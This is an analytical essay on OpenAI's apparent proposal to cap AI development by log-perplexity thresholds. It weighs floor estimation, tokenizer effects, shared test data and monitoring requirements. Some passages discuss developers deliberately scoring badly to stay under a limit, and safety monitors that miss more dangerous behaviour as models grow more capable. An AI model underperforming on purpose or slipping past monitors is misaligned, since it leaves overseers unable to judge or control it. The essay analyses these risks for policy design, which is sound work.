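Having each step remove an equal share of the avoidable loss would be a better rule, but it requires an estimate of the floor. Suppose developers believe the floor is 0.5 and want each step to remove 27%. After a limit of 0.69, they would set the next at 0.64. If the floor is really 0.6, that step removes 56%, about twice what they intended. Assuming a floor of 0.6 would put the next limit at 0.67. If the floor then turned out to be 0.5, the step would remove only about a tenth, and developers would have stopped earlier than they needed to. Anyone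 who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm should therefore assume the highest plausible floor.

A developer can try to estimate the floor as it would the settled level of a test score, by training models with increasing computing power and extrapolating from their results. Suppose a model reaches 0.90, then 0.80 with ten times the computing power, and 0.74 with a hundred times. The second drop is 60% of the first, so if the drops keep shrinking at that rate, the floor is 0.65. If the last result were 0.73, the same method would give 0.57, and if it were 0.75, it would give 0.70. An error of 0.01 in one measurement can move the estimate by more than the gap between one limit and the next.

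### Abilities that log-perplexity misses

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its log-perplexity. In his view, pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, while prompts or further training elicit them. Log-perplexity, on this view, measures the latent abilities.

The distinction is useful, but a safety limit has to cover what people can do with a model. A developer that had reached the limit could keep the same base model and spend its computing power on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. The model might become much more dangerous while its official measure did not change. The "other measurements" in the proposal would have to detect this, and tests of dangerous abilities are the obvious choice.

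He also concedes that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, but argues that further falls in it are likely to bring entirely new abilities, which developers may not be testing for today. This is the best argument for the measure. A limit on log-perplexity would apply before anyone knew which test to build, for example when a model gains a new ability in biology that a cyber test wouldn't detect. But when a model is close to the limit, the measure doesn't help developers decide which safeguards to prepare.

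PYMNTS cites researchers at Google DeepMind as critics, but their paper appeared almost ten months before Pachocki's essay and concerns choosing between models rather than limiting them. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model of a common type copies a long string of bits correctly and with high confidence, it copies some similar string wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity. For example, if a model gives the right bit a probability of nearly 100% in 999 places and 0.1% in one, its log-perplexity is only 0.007, although the copy is wrong.

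Perplexity also depends on a model's confidence, so a more accurate model can score worse. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 80% confident. Its log-perplexity is 0.50. Another model answers 85% correctly but is always 99% confident. Its log-perplexity is 0.70, which is worse, because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. On strings as short as those in its training data, lower log-perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times as long as any in training, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst log-perplexities.

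These toy tasks show why a limit could miss a dangerous change, though they don't show that the broad relationship between log-perplexity and ability fails for large models. Suppose success at a long task depends on one decision in every 1,000 tokens, and a new model raises the probability of the right choice from 10% to 90%. Its log-perplexity falls by only 0.002, about a thirtieth of the distance from 0.76 to 0.69.

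### One number for every developer

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, whom PYMNTS also presents as a critic, in fact welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its figures, though he did not say whether he supports the proposed limits. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, he reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test data. Suleyman called this a special case. For other developers he suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

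bits per byte = log-perplexity / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose one developer's tokens average 4 bytes and its model scores 0.80 per token, while another's average 3.5 bytes and its model scores 0.72. The first model is slightly better, at 0.289 bits per byte against 0.297, although its per-token score looks much worse.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, compared 19 models on a standard English text and found that tokenizers could change perplexity by up to 21.6%. By comparison, the whole step from 0.76 to 0.69 lowers perplexity by about 7%. Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text a model sees. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) reports that increasing this from 16 tokens to 1,024 reduced perplexity by 57% to 62%. No serious developer would test with 16 tokens, but a shared limit still has to specify how much text to use.

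Bits per byte would not solve the problem of different data. OpenAI's test consists of its own code, which a model trained mostly on biology papers might predict badly. That model could stay within the limit while knowing far more about viruses than OpenAI's models do. A shared standard would need several kinds of text, and someone would have to keep them secret, since developers could train on anything public. Companies are also unlikely to share their private code with competitors, so an independent body would be the natural choice to hold the data.

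A limit also gives developers that want to continue a reason to score badly as they approach it, whereas the usual worry with benchmarks is that developers train on the answers to score well. A developer could leave material resembling the test out of its training data, or choose a tokenizer with longer tokens if the limit is on perplexity per token. Testers should therefore compare the result with other signs of ability and investigate any model that predicts text poorly but performs unusually well on tasks.

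Despite these problems, log-perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure the EU AI Act uses. In October, Suleyman told staff that Microsoft's base model outperformed the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the computing power, according to a Business Insider report that IT之家's *在 OpenAI 擅长的领域打败 OpenAI* relays. If he is right, a limit on computing power would treat the two models very differently, even though they predict code about equally well. Better algorithms also make a limit on computing power more permissive, but not a limit on log-perplexity.

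### Why losses fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's graph shows log-perplexity falling much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published how much each cause contributed.

Unlike Anthropic's threshold for acceleration, a limit on the level of log-perplexity does not depend on why progress sped up. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 would be just as capable if people had found every improvement themselves.

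The cause affects how much time is left. If a single large investment produced the fall, progress may slow once developers have used up its benefits. If AI is now finding better training methods, the next fall could come sooner than past results would suggest. A developer that needs a year to build better monitors should have good evidence before assuming that progress will slow.

### Successive thresholds and the response

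Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the proposal on 30 November in a post by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could change as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

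OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model. This is sensible, since OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A monitor would also have to work on models beyond the threshold, which nobody has built yet. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangerous behaviour at a log-perplexity of 0.80, 3% at 0.76 and 9% at 0.72. At 0.72 it would meet a requirement to catch 90%, but if the pattern continued, it would miss 27% at 0.68. Developers should therefore have to show that a monitor would be good enough at both the current threshold and the next one.

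OpenAI had asked other companies to publish comparable figures. thezvi thought that securities law might prevent Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, from doing so until mid-December. But on 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and is eager to work on shared measures. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system for pacing development would need to offset. He also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The two companies agree on publishing loss but disagree on how far to rely on it.

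Others called for restraint without adopting the measure. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang urged progress on safety and security. According to an Axios article reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Amodei wanted Congress to require independent audits and suggested giving the government power to block training or releases.

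David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules more easily than small ones. A limit on log-perplexity would be less open to this objection, because a small company could calculate the number cheaply and might have to do little else if its model was far from the limit. But small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download and modify them, so being far from the limit should not exempt a developer from testing for specific dangers.
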